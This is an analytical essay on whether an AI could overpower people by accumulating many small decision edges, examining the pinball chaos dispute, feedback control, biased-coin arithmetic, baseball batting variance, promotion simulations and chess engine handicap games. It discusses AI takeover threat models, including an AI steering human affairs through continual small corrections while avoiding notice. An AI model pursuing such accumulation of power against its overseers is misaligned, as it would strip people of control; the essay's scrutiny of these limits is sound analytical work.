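# Accumulating small decision edges as a route to decisive advantage

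## The argument from small edges

The argument from small edges is that an artificial intelligence could overpower people by making slightly better decisions than its opponents many thousands of times over, without needing to foresee the distant future. The gains would add up, as a casino earns a steady income from games that it wins only a little more often than its customers do. The argument is a reply to sceptics, who reason that the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and that even a superintelligence (a system far beyond people in every intellectual skill) would therefore get little strategic use out of its intelligence.

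*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes an example of the kind of plan that sceptics object to. A confined AI system says one sentence to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This leads to a sequence of events too intricate for any human to follow, ending with microscopic factories that can kill everyone. According to the page, chaos rules out this plan because one link in the chain depends on something that no intelligence can predict. The sceptics are right about that, but an AI doesn't need such a plan if small edges are enough.

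### The pinball dispute

Much of the disagreement was over an argument about pinball. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, imagined a physicist's version of the game. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with a gap L between each pair. The ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible, but cannot affect it after launch.

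Two balls launched on parallel paths a tiny distance apart strike the curved disk at slightly different angles, and reflection doubles the difference. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, where L is the gap between disks and R is the disk radius. Heninger chose a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, which makes 2L/R equal to 5. After N bounces, the distance between the paths is at least 5^N times what it was at launch.

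An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre wide. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so an error of one atom's width at launch determines whether the ball hits the next disk. A launch accurate to a tenth of a millimetre goes astray by the fourth bounce, and making it a million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds only eight bounces. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concluded that no intelligence can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, and that chaos therefore limits skill.

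Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI and statistics, accepted the geometry but thought the conclusion did not follow, because the calculation does not include a player. Heninger's remarks about skill would read the same if the number of bounces were 120 instead of 12, he pointed out, so the number cannot support them. Real experts, meanwhile, do very well at pinball. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and repeatedly shoot it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers. Heninger describes this technique himself, and adds in a note that it makes for a boring game. If a player can keep this up until he collapses from lack of sleep, chaos is not what limits him.

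Branwen has the stronger argument. Heninger's proof is about a ball that nobody touches, and it implies a limit on skill only if the player cannot avoid the region where the ball is out of reach. That is true in some situations. Once the ball is loose among the disks, the player can only predict its path, and those predictions soon fail. How much of politics, war or business resembles the disks, where the player cannot intervene, and how much resembles the flippers, where the player can, is a factual question that the proof cannot settle.

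The other AI Impacts page treats this point more carefully. It acknowledges that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table. It also accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even under chaos, though each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. This is awkward for the sceptic, because the argument from small edges requires only some advantage.

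### Feedback control

Branwen also argued that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can replace one another, so an agent that reacts very quickly can get by with poor forecasts and weak interventions. Engineers call this quick method feedback control, which means making frequent small corrections based on fresh observations instead of relying on a long forecast. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off. It keeps the room warm without predicting when the sun will come out or when someone will open a window. Fusion reactors use the same method to hold their plasma, which is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems did not keep correcting it.

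Heninger's own figures show why this works. Suppose the player could reach under the glass to put the ball back on course, and an error of up to 2 cm, the radius of a disk, were tolerable. The accuracy needed for each correction would then depend on how often the player makes one.

| Player corrects the ball | Accuracy needed at each correction |
|---|---|
| after every bounce | 4 mm |
| after every 3 bounces | 0.16 mm |
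| after every 6 bounces | about a thousandth of a millimetre |
| after every 12 bounces | less than the width of an atom |

The table does not include the total number of bounces. The ball can bounce a million times, because the error starts afresh at each correction. A player who corrects after every bounce can keep the ball in play all afternoon with a horizon (how far ahead in time a prediction reaches) of one bounce. A player who waits longer also needs more power, because they have to push the ball further to bring it back.

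Small edges accumulate only if the agent can observe at least as fast as errors grow, has a strong and quick enough means of acting, and has permission to use it, or at least nobody preventing it. Pinball players, for example, can hit the ball only with two flippers, because a sheet of glass keeps them from touching it. *The Predictioneer's Predicament* (2020) makes a similar point with a baseball batter, whose brain projects where the ball will be a moment later. This prediction is useful because the batter can act on it almost immediately. If an adviser with an equally good forecast must first convince a committee, the forecast may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it.

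Steering by small edges also takes continuous effort. People can influence the weather to some degree, for instance by seeding clouds, even though forecasts become useless beyond about ten days. But as AI Impacts observes, anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust the inputs daily as uncertainty grew. If they stopped for a fortnight, they would lose control. An AI that steered human affairs this way would be more exposed than the one in the story, which speaks a single sentence and waits, because it would have to keep watching and acting, and every action would give somebody a chance to notice. Its opponents can use feedback too. They can push back against the effects of a clever plan without understanding it, provided they see the effects soon enough.

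Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's view that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge that it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies mainly that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of the human level. An advocate of small edges could accept Pinker's premise, since feedback control depends on observation. The need for observation still limits the pace, because an agent cannot learn from its corrections faster than the world responds to them, and some responses take years.

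### Four premises and a conclusion

Each correction is a decision, and one party can make it a little better than another. Call the average amount by which one party's decision beats an opponent's, or beats a decision that would merely break even, its edge. The argument then needs four premises:

1. The AI has a small edge over its opponents across many matters.
2. It gets to make very many decisions on which it has that edge.
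3. It keeps its gains and puts them to use.
4. Its opponents do not copy it, leave, unite against it or change the rules in time.

The conclusion is that the AI ends up with a decisive advantage. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) described a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. This section uses a slightly more general definition that also fits a market or a league. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the other parties together can no longer stop or reverse it. A casino that beats its customers every year does not have one, because the city council could still close it.

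Chaos threatens the argument mainly by casting doubt on whether the AI has an edge at all. If outcomes in some field were pure luck, better judgment would give the AI no advantage there, however many decisions it made. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have proposed a milder version of this worry, that high intelligence helps less as goals lie further in the future. Feedback control is a partial answer because it breaks a distant goal into near ones, but it does not help with a one-time decision that cannot be corrected afterwards.

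The number of decisions depends heavily on the field. Ten thousand decisions take 27 years at one a day and less than three hours at one a second. Software can make more decisions by running many copies at once, but only if the field has more decisions to make. A thousand copies of a brilliant campaign strategist still get one presidential election every four years. If the copies all share a mistake, their decisions are also worth much less than the same number of independent ones.

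Gains do not always carry over. A profitable trade leaves the trader with more money to trade, but winning a chess game does not give the player an extra pawn in the next. The step from "richer" to "unstoppable" depends mostly on the claim about opponents. An edge is a difference between two parties, so it disappears once the other side learns to decide equally well, and it earns nothing if the other side refuses to take part.

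### A coin that wins 51% of the time

A biased coin illustrates the arithmetic behind the argument. Suppose it lands in the AI's favour 51% of the time, and each toss wins or loses one unit. The edge is 0.51 minus 0.49, or 0.02 units per toss. The noise, which is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the quality of the decision, has a standard deviation of almost exactly 1 unit. That is about fifty times the edge, so an observer wouldn't notice the bias from a single toss.

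Over many tosses the edge comes to outweigh the noise, because the total edge grows in proportion to the number of tosses and the total noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 tosses the AI's expected lead is 2 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and its chance of being ahead is about 58% if a tie counts as half. After 10,000 tosses the expected lead is 200 units, with a standard deviation of 100, and the chance is about 98%. In general, with an edge e and noise σ per toss, the expected lead after n tosses is e√n/σ standard deviations. An edge half as large therefore needs four times as many tosses to give the same chance of being ahead. All of this assumes that the luck and errors in one decision are independent of those in another, which is often untrue of real decisions.

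So far the AI has staked one unit each time, whatever it had already won, so its gains have added up without compounding. Gains compound when the AI uses them to make later gains larger. The simplest way to do this is to stake a fixed share of current wealth. The table compares two bettors who start with 100 units and toss the same 51% coin. One always stakes 1 unit and can borrow to keep betting if it runs out. The other always stakes 1% of what it has. The last two columns give the median, the result that half of all such bettors would exceed.

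| Tosses | Chance that the 1-unit bettor is ahead | Median wealth, staking 1 unit | Median wealth, staking 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 102 | 101.5 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 120 | 116 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 300 | 448 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 2,100 | about 327 million |

Compounding starts out slightly behind. A 1% gain followed by a 1% loss leaves a bettor with 99.99% of the original sum, and this small leak eats a quarter of the growth. By 10,000 tosses the compounding bettor has multiplied its wealth about 4.5-fold and the other has only tripled it. Compounding also carries more risk at that stage: about 7% of compounding bettors are still below their starting point, against 2% of the others. (Without credit, about 2% of those who stake 1 unit would at some point lose all they had, and a bettor with nothing left has no use for an edge.)

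A decisive advantage, if one came at all, would come from the last row. A party that begins with 1% of all wealth must grow 99-fold to match everybody else put together. That takes about 31,000 tosses with the compounding coin, and 490,000 with stakes fixed at 1% of the party's original wealth. Both figures hold only if everyone else's wealth stays the same and the last bet is as easy to place as the first, and neither assumption looks safe. To continue past the bottom of the table, the AI would have to find somebody willing to accept a bet of more than 3 million units from an opponent that has been winning for 100,000 tosses. Every edge has a capacity, which is the largest stake on which it is still profitable. Beyond that point, growth falls back from compounding to plain accumulation or stops altogether.

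### "Slightly more consistently better"

People seldom lay out the argument in these parts. A more typical version is the post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*. Its writer has a low opinion of most arguments about AI risk, including those in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but accepts the book's conclusion. The writer sees nothing extraordinary in an AI that improves itself, since people improve themselves and their surroundings every day. In the writer's view, the real danger is that an AI will be "slightly more consistently better at most things than us", and that this is enough to take all power from people within a fairly short time.

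The evidence comes from a video game, loosely modelled on Dota 2, in which two teams of five compete. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player sits between 2,000 and 2,500. If every extra 1,500 points let a player's team win 75% of otherwise even games, each step would give odds of 3:1. There are eight such steps from 2,000 to 14,000, so if the odds multiply at each step, the best player's team has odds of 3^8:1, or 6,561:1, of winning. The writer thinks even this is too low, because stronger players also cope better with randomness, and adds that a drunk chess grandmaster can beat ten people at once without seeing the boards.

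The multiplication is correct, and rating systems usually work this way. But the example uses large edges. A player at each step wins three games out of four, and the example multiplies eight such steps to compare an average player with the best in the world. With a slight edge of 51:49, eight steps multiply to only 1.38:1, which means winning 58% of games. It would take about 220 such steps to reach 6,561:1.

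The example can be partly defended. A game is itself made of many decisions, and a player who wins three games in four may do so because hundreds of their choices were each slightly better than the opponent's. The 51% coin shows how many choices that could take. If the winner of a contest is whoever is ahead after a fixed number of tosses, the coin wins 75% of contests of about 1,100 tosses, and its odds of winning reach 6,561:1 in contests of roughly 33,000. So a tiny edge can produce near-certain victory. But the post doesn't measure how much better the expert's single decisions are or how many of them a game contains, so readers can't tell whether the expert wins through a small edge repeated very often or a large one.

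The post is weakest on opponents. Its writer defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens in spite of active opposition, then supposes an AI with more of it than all humans have. The conclusion follows at once, as the writer says, because the supposition already contains it. An AI that decides better than any combination of people working against it can by definition deal with every alliance and every change of rules they might try. The dispute is over whether a system slightly better than each of its opponents could also handle all of them together.

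The remaining condition, "consistently", is stricter than it seems, because an edge is an average and rare disasters count towards it in full. If an agent gains two cents on an average decision, as with the coin, an extra twenty-dollar loss on one decision in a thousand wipes out the gain. Gus Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, contrasts the AI agents now on the market, whose reliability he thinks lags far behind their capability, with Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo started in a fenced-off part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and dependable sunshine, and spent over a decade on the problem before it opened the fully driverless service to the public. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people have on the same roads. That is a sizeable and consistent edge, but in a single activity. Skorburg thinks the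 gap between capability and reliability protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now, but he does not expect it to last forever.

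## Baseball: when small differences add up

A good batter is like the 51% coin. He gets a hit only slightly more often than a mediocre batter does, but he bats hundreds of times a season. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson calculated how little skill matters in a single at-bat. He had been arguing with a colleague about whether luck decides many games, through things like windblown balls and patches of mud, or whether good teams usually win. Both were right, because luck can decide a single game but tends to even out over many.

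### One at bat

A player's batting average is the fraction of his official turns at bat ("at bats") that end in a hit. Abelson assumed that regular major league players had a mean average of .270 with a standard deviation of .025, which puts most of them between the low .200s and the low .300s. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely outcomes spread. Abelson asked how much of the variance in a single at bat comes from differences in skill.

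If a hit counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of one at bat across all players is p(1 − p), where p is the overall batting average. With p at .270, that is .270 × .730, or .1971. The standard deviation of players' batting averages is .025, so differences between players contribute .025², or .000625. That is .00317 of the total, so skill explains about 0.3% of the variance. The other .1965 is noise, with a standard deviation of .443 hits.

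Abelson found this hard to believe. He asked the faculty and graduate students of his department to estimate the figure, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%. Only one person guessed too low. He looked for a flaw in the calculation and found none. Even the choice between an excellent batter (.320) and a poor one (.220) explains only 1.3% of the variance in the outcome of the at-bat.

Some of the surprise is due to the measure, because percentages of variance are based on squares and so exaggerate differences. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) describes a game that pays 5 cents if a nickel lands heads and 10 cents if a dime does. The dime explains 80% of the variance in winnings and the nickel 20%, although the dime is worth only twice as much. A batter one standard deviation above the mean has an edge of .025 hits per at bat, or about 9% more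 hits than the average player. The noise is about 18 times as large as this edge, compared with fifty times for the 51% coin. Batting skill is therefore the stronger edge, but it is still almost undetectable in a single at bat.

### A season

As with the coin, luck averages out over many at bats. The noise variance of a player's average over n at bats is .1965/n. Skill therefore explains this share of the variance between players' averages:

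.000625 / (.000625 + .1965/n), which is about n / (n + 314).

| At bats per player | Share of variance that skill explains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 314 | 50% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 94% |

James Hanley, a biostatistician at McGill University, used the same formula in a reply to Abelson that he drafted in 1986 and never submitted. He was struck by how slowly luck averages out. Someone trying to tell a .320 batter from a .220 batter by their records would still have about a 20% chance of getting it wrong after 25 at bats from each. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 100 at bats from each, and a typical major-league player has about 550 in a season. Those two batters are four standard deviations apart, so a typical edge would take far longer to notice, both for opponents and for the player who has it.

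A team also usually needs several hits close together to score, so Abelson expected skill to matter more for a team than for one player. A rough calculation supports him. Three .270 batters in a row all get hits about 2.0% of the time, and three .295 batters about 2.6% of the time. The better trio gets 9% more hits but 30% more three-hit streaks.

The gains don't last long, though. A runner still on base when the inning ends adds nothing to the score, and every team begins the next season with no wins. Small edges accumulate within a season but compound very little from one season to the next. Reputation does carry over, and Funder and Ozer put the salary difference between a .200 and a .300 batter in the millions of dollars. Much of the edge's value therefore goes to the player, and any rival team can bid for him.

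### Social life as a series of at bats

Abelson wrote that researchers should take a tiny share of variance seriously only if they are statistically sure that it is above zero and if the effects accumulate substantially in practice. He suggested, without giving data, that effects might accumulate this way in schooling, advertising, and repeated decisions by policy makers who share an ideology.

Funder and Ozer extended the idea to social life, suggesting that every social encounter could count as a psychological at bat. They imagine an agreeable student who moves into a dormitory and has 20 social interactions a day, which gives her 550 at bats in less than a month. If the correlation between agreeableness and the success of one interaction is .05, close to the .056 that they derive from Abelson's figures, her popularity should by then be as noticeable as a good batter's success at the end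 of a season.

The correlation is hypothetical, as they acknowledge. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the student meets the same few dozen people over and over, not 550 strangers. Someone who disliked her on Monday will probably still dislike her on Tuesday. Her encounters are therefore much less independent than at bats, so luck averages out more slowly.

In *Small Effects*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) made a wider defence of small effects, arguing that most psychological phenomena have many causes, each with a small effect. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, worried about how researchers were using this defence. Of the 48 works that had cited *Small Effects* by February 2022, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered any argument against that importance. They also listed processes that work against accumulation.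 People get used to a repeated stimulus, and they return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad news. They may also resist an influence, as when a person who senses that others hold a stereotype about him goes out of his way to disprove it.

An effect may also not hold in a new setting. American marriage programmes based on research with middle-class couples were tried with poorer couples at eight sites. They helped at one site, had no effect at six and did harm at one. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, asked for evidence that effects accumulate, or at least for reasoning that others could test and refute. That seems fair, because even with schooling, the first of Abelson's suggestions, accumulation can't be assumed. The benefits of educational and other behavioural programmes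 often fade after the programme ends, and according to *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think* (2026), the standard way of combining studies makes them look more lasting than they are.

Pitchers study batters and adjust to them, so a player's batting average already reflects his opponents' countermeasures. A test of an AI against people who are not yet trying to counter it doesn't show how much of its edge would remain once they did.

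### When the long run shrinks an effect

An effect can shrink over time even if nobody gets used to it or resists it. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* in July 2026, makes this case with a statistical illustration. It calls Abelson's assumptions restrictive and unlikely to hold in psychological research, and warns that even small departures from them can greatly change the long-term effect.

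The baseball example favours accumulation in two ways. A player's true average is the same at every at bat, and his luck starts afresh each time. Both features can be relaxed with a little algebra. Let s be the share of variance that some factor explains on one occasion. Let a be the correlation of that factor between any two occasions, and b the correlation of everything else that affects the outcome. The factor's share in the average of n occasions is then

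s[1 + (n − 1)a] / (s[1 + (n − 1)a] + (1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)b]).

The share grows if a is larger than b and shrinks if a is smaller. The table shows this for a factor that explains 1% of the variance on one occasion.

| Correlation of the factor (a) | Correlation of everything else (b) | Share over 100 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
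| 0 | 0.5 | 0.02% |

Baseball is in the top row, the best possible case. Sleep would be near the bottom. A good night's sleep may help a batter in one game, but over a season most players sleep well about equally often, while differences in strength and eyesight remain. Sleep therefore explains less of the difference in players' results over a season than in a single game.

The second row is closer to the case of the student in the dormitory, because agreeableness is only one of many lasting influences on popularity, and the others accumulate too. A true batting average already includes every lasting influence on a player's hitting, so the only noise is luck.

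The algebra can't show how often effects shrink in practice, but companies that run long experiments on their users have some experience with this. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports on a workshop where most participants did not think short-run gains turning into long-run losses was a common problem. They thought the published literature exaggerates these reversals because they are interesting, but agreed that effects can grow or shrink enough to change a decision. On this evidence, a small gain will usually remain a gain, but multiplying it by the number of repetitions is a poor way to predict the total.

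All this assumes that the direction of the effect is known, and with small effects it often isn't. Davis-Stober and colleagues (2023) imagined two laboratories that run the same study of a treatment. One reports its results correctly. A fault in the other's software randomly swaps the labels "treatment" and "control" half the time. With an effect of 0.15 standard deviations and 45 people per group, each laboratory would have to repeat the study at least 54 times before anyone could reliably tell their results apart. Anyone who wants to profit from small edges faces the same difficulty, and if they mistake a 2% loss per decision for a 2% gain, the losses will accumulate just as steadily.

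### Promotions

Gains carry over better in a company's promotion system than in baseball, because the winner of one round keeps the higher post and competes from there. Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich (1996) simulated a company with several levels, in which bias against women accounted for only 1% of the variance in performance ratings. According to *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a page on Lane's website, this bias could still cause large differences between the proportions of men and women who reached the higher levels.

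If a company employs equal numbers of men and women, a bias that explains 1% of the variance in ratings puts women's average rating a fifth of a standard deviation below men's. *simulator.py*, a public program that simulates this kind of promotion contest, has 1,425 posts on eight levels, from 500 at the bottom to 10 at the top. If the ten top posts simply went to the ten people with the highest ratings, women would get about 36% of them.

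The gap arises differently from the gap between batters. Each round of the program selects people from further along the upper end of the distribution, where a small shift in the mean makes a larger proportional difference. Employees keep the same rating throughout, so repeated rounds do not average out luck. The effect is limited, though, and women would still make up about 27% of the highest-rated one in a million.

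*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) extended the model to companies of different sizes. The large company had 27,531 managers on seven levels, and the small one had 757 on five. Smaller companies tended to have more women near the top, partly because there were fewer competitors between the bottom and the top. With a bias that explained 5% of the variance, women still held more than 17% of upper posts, the share the simulation was meant to reproduce. The results came closer to real companies only with other obstacles added, such as a division between line and staff jobs.

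The original result also depends on conditions that real companies may not meet. *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) repeated the 1996 simulation and found that the male advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to build up. It also required a constant bias, the same spread of ratings for men and women, and a low, steady rate of random departures. The bias had less effect when more people left or when leaving depended more on performance. A difference between men and women in the spread of ratings often mattered more than the difference in their averages.

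This result only partly supports the argument from small edges. In the simulation, a persistent edge over many rounds, with winners keeping what they win, produces a large and unfair gap. But the gap takes decades to develop, and the disadvantaged group still holds a substantial share of the top posts.

### Correlated decisions

The square-root rule behind the 51% coin requires independent tosses. Suppose instead that each of n decisions has noise with standard deviation σ, and that the average correlation between two decisions is r. The variance of the total is the sum of n separate variances and n(n − 1) shared terms:

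nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ².

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. An average of m independent decisions would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent decisions the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never passes it. At a correlation of 0.01, no number of decisions is worth more than 100 independent ones. Such a correlation would be hard to notice, because two tosses of the coin would match about 50.5% of the time instead of 50%.

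| Tosses of the 51% coin | Chance of being ahead, r = 0 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 58% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 67% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 73% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 74% | 58% |

If the tosses are correlated, the expected lead after 10,000 tosses is still 200 units. But with r = 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 100 units to about 1,000, and the coin's owner has roughly one chance in six of being more than 800 units behind. These figures assume that the total is roughly bell-shaped.

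Web companies face a similar limit when they test small changes to their sites. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) observes that a business can do very well by accumulating many small improvements, but that the variance of some measurements stops falling after about two weeks. A user with a slow connection has slow pages every day, so a third week of data from her adds little. In other fields, a shared shock links the decisions, as when many trading funds with similar positions lost money together in August 2007.

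An AI could raise the ceiling by spreading its decisions over unrelated fields. If decisions within each field had a correlation of 0.01 and those in different fields had none, a hundred fields would together be worth up to 10,000 independent decisions, enough to restore the coin's 98% chance. But the average correlation over all decisions would have to be no more than about 0.0001, which is hard for copies of a single system to achieve. A flaw in the system's training could affect its judgment of both shipping prices and election polls, although the two have little else in common.

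## Chess: hundredths of a pawn per move

In chess, a computer can grade each move by comparing it with every alternative, so researchers can measure a player's edge one decision at a time. Baseball records are a poor guide to any single decision, because a batter can judge a pitch perfectly and still hit the ball straight at a fielder. Chess players also see the whole board, so hidden information can't explain a bad move as it can in poker.

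### Ratings and errors

Chess federations rate players with a system that Arpad Elo devised. It turns the difference d between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Players gain points when they score better than expected and lose points when they do worse. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) lists masters as generally rated 2200 or above, grandmasters as typically above 2500, and world champions since 1972 as around 2800.

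Chess programs, called engines, measure advantage in pawns. An evaluation of +1.00 means that a player's advantage is about equal to having one extra pawn with everything else equal. The engine scores each legal move by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. If the best move scores +0.42 and the player chooses one that scores +0.30, the error is 0.12 pawns.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, and Guy Haworth of the University of Reading ran the chess engine Rybka 3 over thousands of games between players of nearly equal rating. They skipped the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. They also scaled the errors, because people are less careful about small differences when one side is already far ahead. At a lead of x pawns, a small loss counts for 1/(1 + x) of its size. Slipping from a level position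 to half a pawn behind therefore counts as 0.41 pawns, while slipping from three pawns ahead to two and a half counts as 0.13.

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, then estimated how large an error players of each rating would make on average over one fixed set of positions, taken from world championship games. A straight line fits the results fairly well:

rating = 3571 − 15413 × error.

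| Rating | Average scaled error per move, in pawns | Rating from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.0572 | 2689 |
| 2600 | 0.0624 | 2609 |
| 2500 | 0.0689 | 2509 |
| 2400 | 0.0749 | 2417 |
| 2300 | 0.0843 | 2272 |
| 2200 | 0.0883 | 2210 |

Dividing 100 by 15,413 gives 0.0065, so a player who scores 64% against an opponent chooses moves that are better by about two-thirds of a hundredth of a pawn. Regan estimates that a game contains about 30 important decisions, so the advantage comes to about a fifth of a pawn per game.

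The noise in each move is much larger than the edge. Suppose a game were just a running tally of errors, and the player with the smaller total after 30 moves won. For an edge of 0.0065 pawns per move to produce a 64% score, the noise would have to be about 0.1 pawns per move, or 15 times the edge. This calculation ignores draws, but the ratio is close to that for a good batter. With this much noise, it takes many moves to measure a player's skill. Regan analysed 373 moves that the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin played at the 2011 Canadian Open and estimated his rating at 2412, with a margin of more than 200 points either way. Benjamin's international rating was 2553, and his results in the event were those of a 2688 player.

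### How far to trust the fit

The formula comes from a working draft and relies on an obsolete engine, Rybka 3. Regan and Haworth estimated the engine's rating at 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used, which is lower than the ratings of the best players it was grading. Their model also treats every move as an independent choice, although players often follow a plan for several moves.

All the games were between humans, and the formula doesn't extend well to engines. Setting the error to zero gives 3571 as the rating of perfect play. Regan thought this reasonable in 2012 because a 2800 player who could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent would score 1%. That score corresponds to a gap of about 800 points, which puts the ceiling near 3600. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), he judged that ceiling too low. Another measure, how often a player chooses one of the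 engine's top three moves, reaches 100% at a rating of about 4000, which agrees better with the ratings of today's engines.

Regan also found that some of his straight-line relationships curved when he extended the data from players rated 1600–2700 to those rated 1000–2800. The curve was clear in how often players chose the engine's top move, but much less clear in their average error. This may be partly because the official ratings of weaker players are distorted. He gave no new formula, so 0.0065 pawns is best taken as a rough figure for strong human players.

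### Turning a fraction of a pawn into a win

A fifth of a pawn does not win a game by itself, but chess lets a player keep gains and use them. A captured piece never comes back, and nobody can change the rules halfway through. A lead also makes further gains easier. Five pieces against four is a modest lead, but if the players exchange four pairs, the leader has one piece left and the opponent has none. An extra pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a queen.

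Opponents also play worse once they are behind. Regan and Haworth found that players made significantly larger errors when they stood worse than when they stood better by the same amount. Some of these errors may be sensible gambles, since a losing player has reason to try a trick that an engine would refute but a human might miss. Either way, the leader's advantage tends to compound within a game.

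Once a lead reaches a threshold, usually between one extra pawn and an extra piece, the leader can force a win with routine play. With a smaller lead, the game often ends in a draw and the lead earns nothing. Unlike a casino's margin, which is kept to the last cent, a chess player's margin matters only because it might cross this threshold. In Regan's figures, players rated 2200 lose 0.0311 more pawns per move to errors than players rated 2700, which adds up to nearly a whole pawn in 30 moves. The Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 95% across that 500-point gap.

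Even a slight superiority becomes visible over many games. The Top Chess Engine Championship ends each season with a 100-game match between two engines. According to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts, the April 2026 final ended 59–41, and the losers of the previous six finals scored between 41.5 and 48 points. A score of 59% corresponds to a rating lead of about 63 points.

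### Starting a rook down

Handicap games test whether better moves can make up for a large initial shortage of resources. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. On the website Lichess, its developers run special versions that start each game without a knight, a rook or even the queen.

On 29 November 2025, Leela played 31 games without one of its rooks against strong players gathered at a chess club in Jerusalem. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. The humans each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, and it performed like a player rated 2321. Most of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old, so their ratings probably lagged behind their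 strength.

No human won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90–92%. Lichess calculates accuracy from how much a player's moves reduce their winning chances. The winners were bound to have high accuracy, since they began with a winning position and kept it, but their margin for error was surprisingly small. Leela typically reduced its deficit bit by bit until the human made one serious mistake that brought the game close, and then won as the human made further small errors.

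These results fit Regan's formula better than one might expect. The formula gives a 2166 player an average error of 0.091 pawns per move. The organisers value a rook at about four pawns at the start of a game, which is 1.6 pawns on Regan's scale. An opponent who never erred would make that up in about 18 moves. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Regan left such lopsided positions out of his data. But it shows that Leela's edge over these players was not tiny, since 0.091 pawns per move would be 14 times the edge that gives a 64% score. The Jerusalem games are good evidence that a large edge per move can overcome a large deficit, but much weaker evidence about small edges.

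In March 2026, the organisers tried a bigger handicap. Leela started without its queen and its opponent without one knight, and they offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that, with three minutes per player, Leela scored more than 86% over the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster. The organisers then added one second per move. After more than 400 further games, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 at blitz, had won the prize, by 20–14. The next best result was 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score. A second challenge, in which Leela plays without either knight, opened on 21 March.

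Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that blitz proves little because people make silly mistakes with only seconds to move. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who set up the challenge, partly agreed in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026). He wrote that simple tactics decided some of the games, but that Leela won others because its opponents made several small errors. He added that at full queen odds, a human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

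### Making opponents err more

Regan projected every player's errors onto the same set of positions, so his figures hold difficulty constant. In a real game the players choose the positions, and a strong player can steer towards ones that the opponent will handle badly, so part of the edge can come from making the opponent's moves worse.

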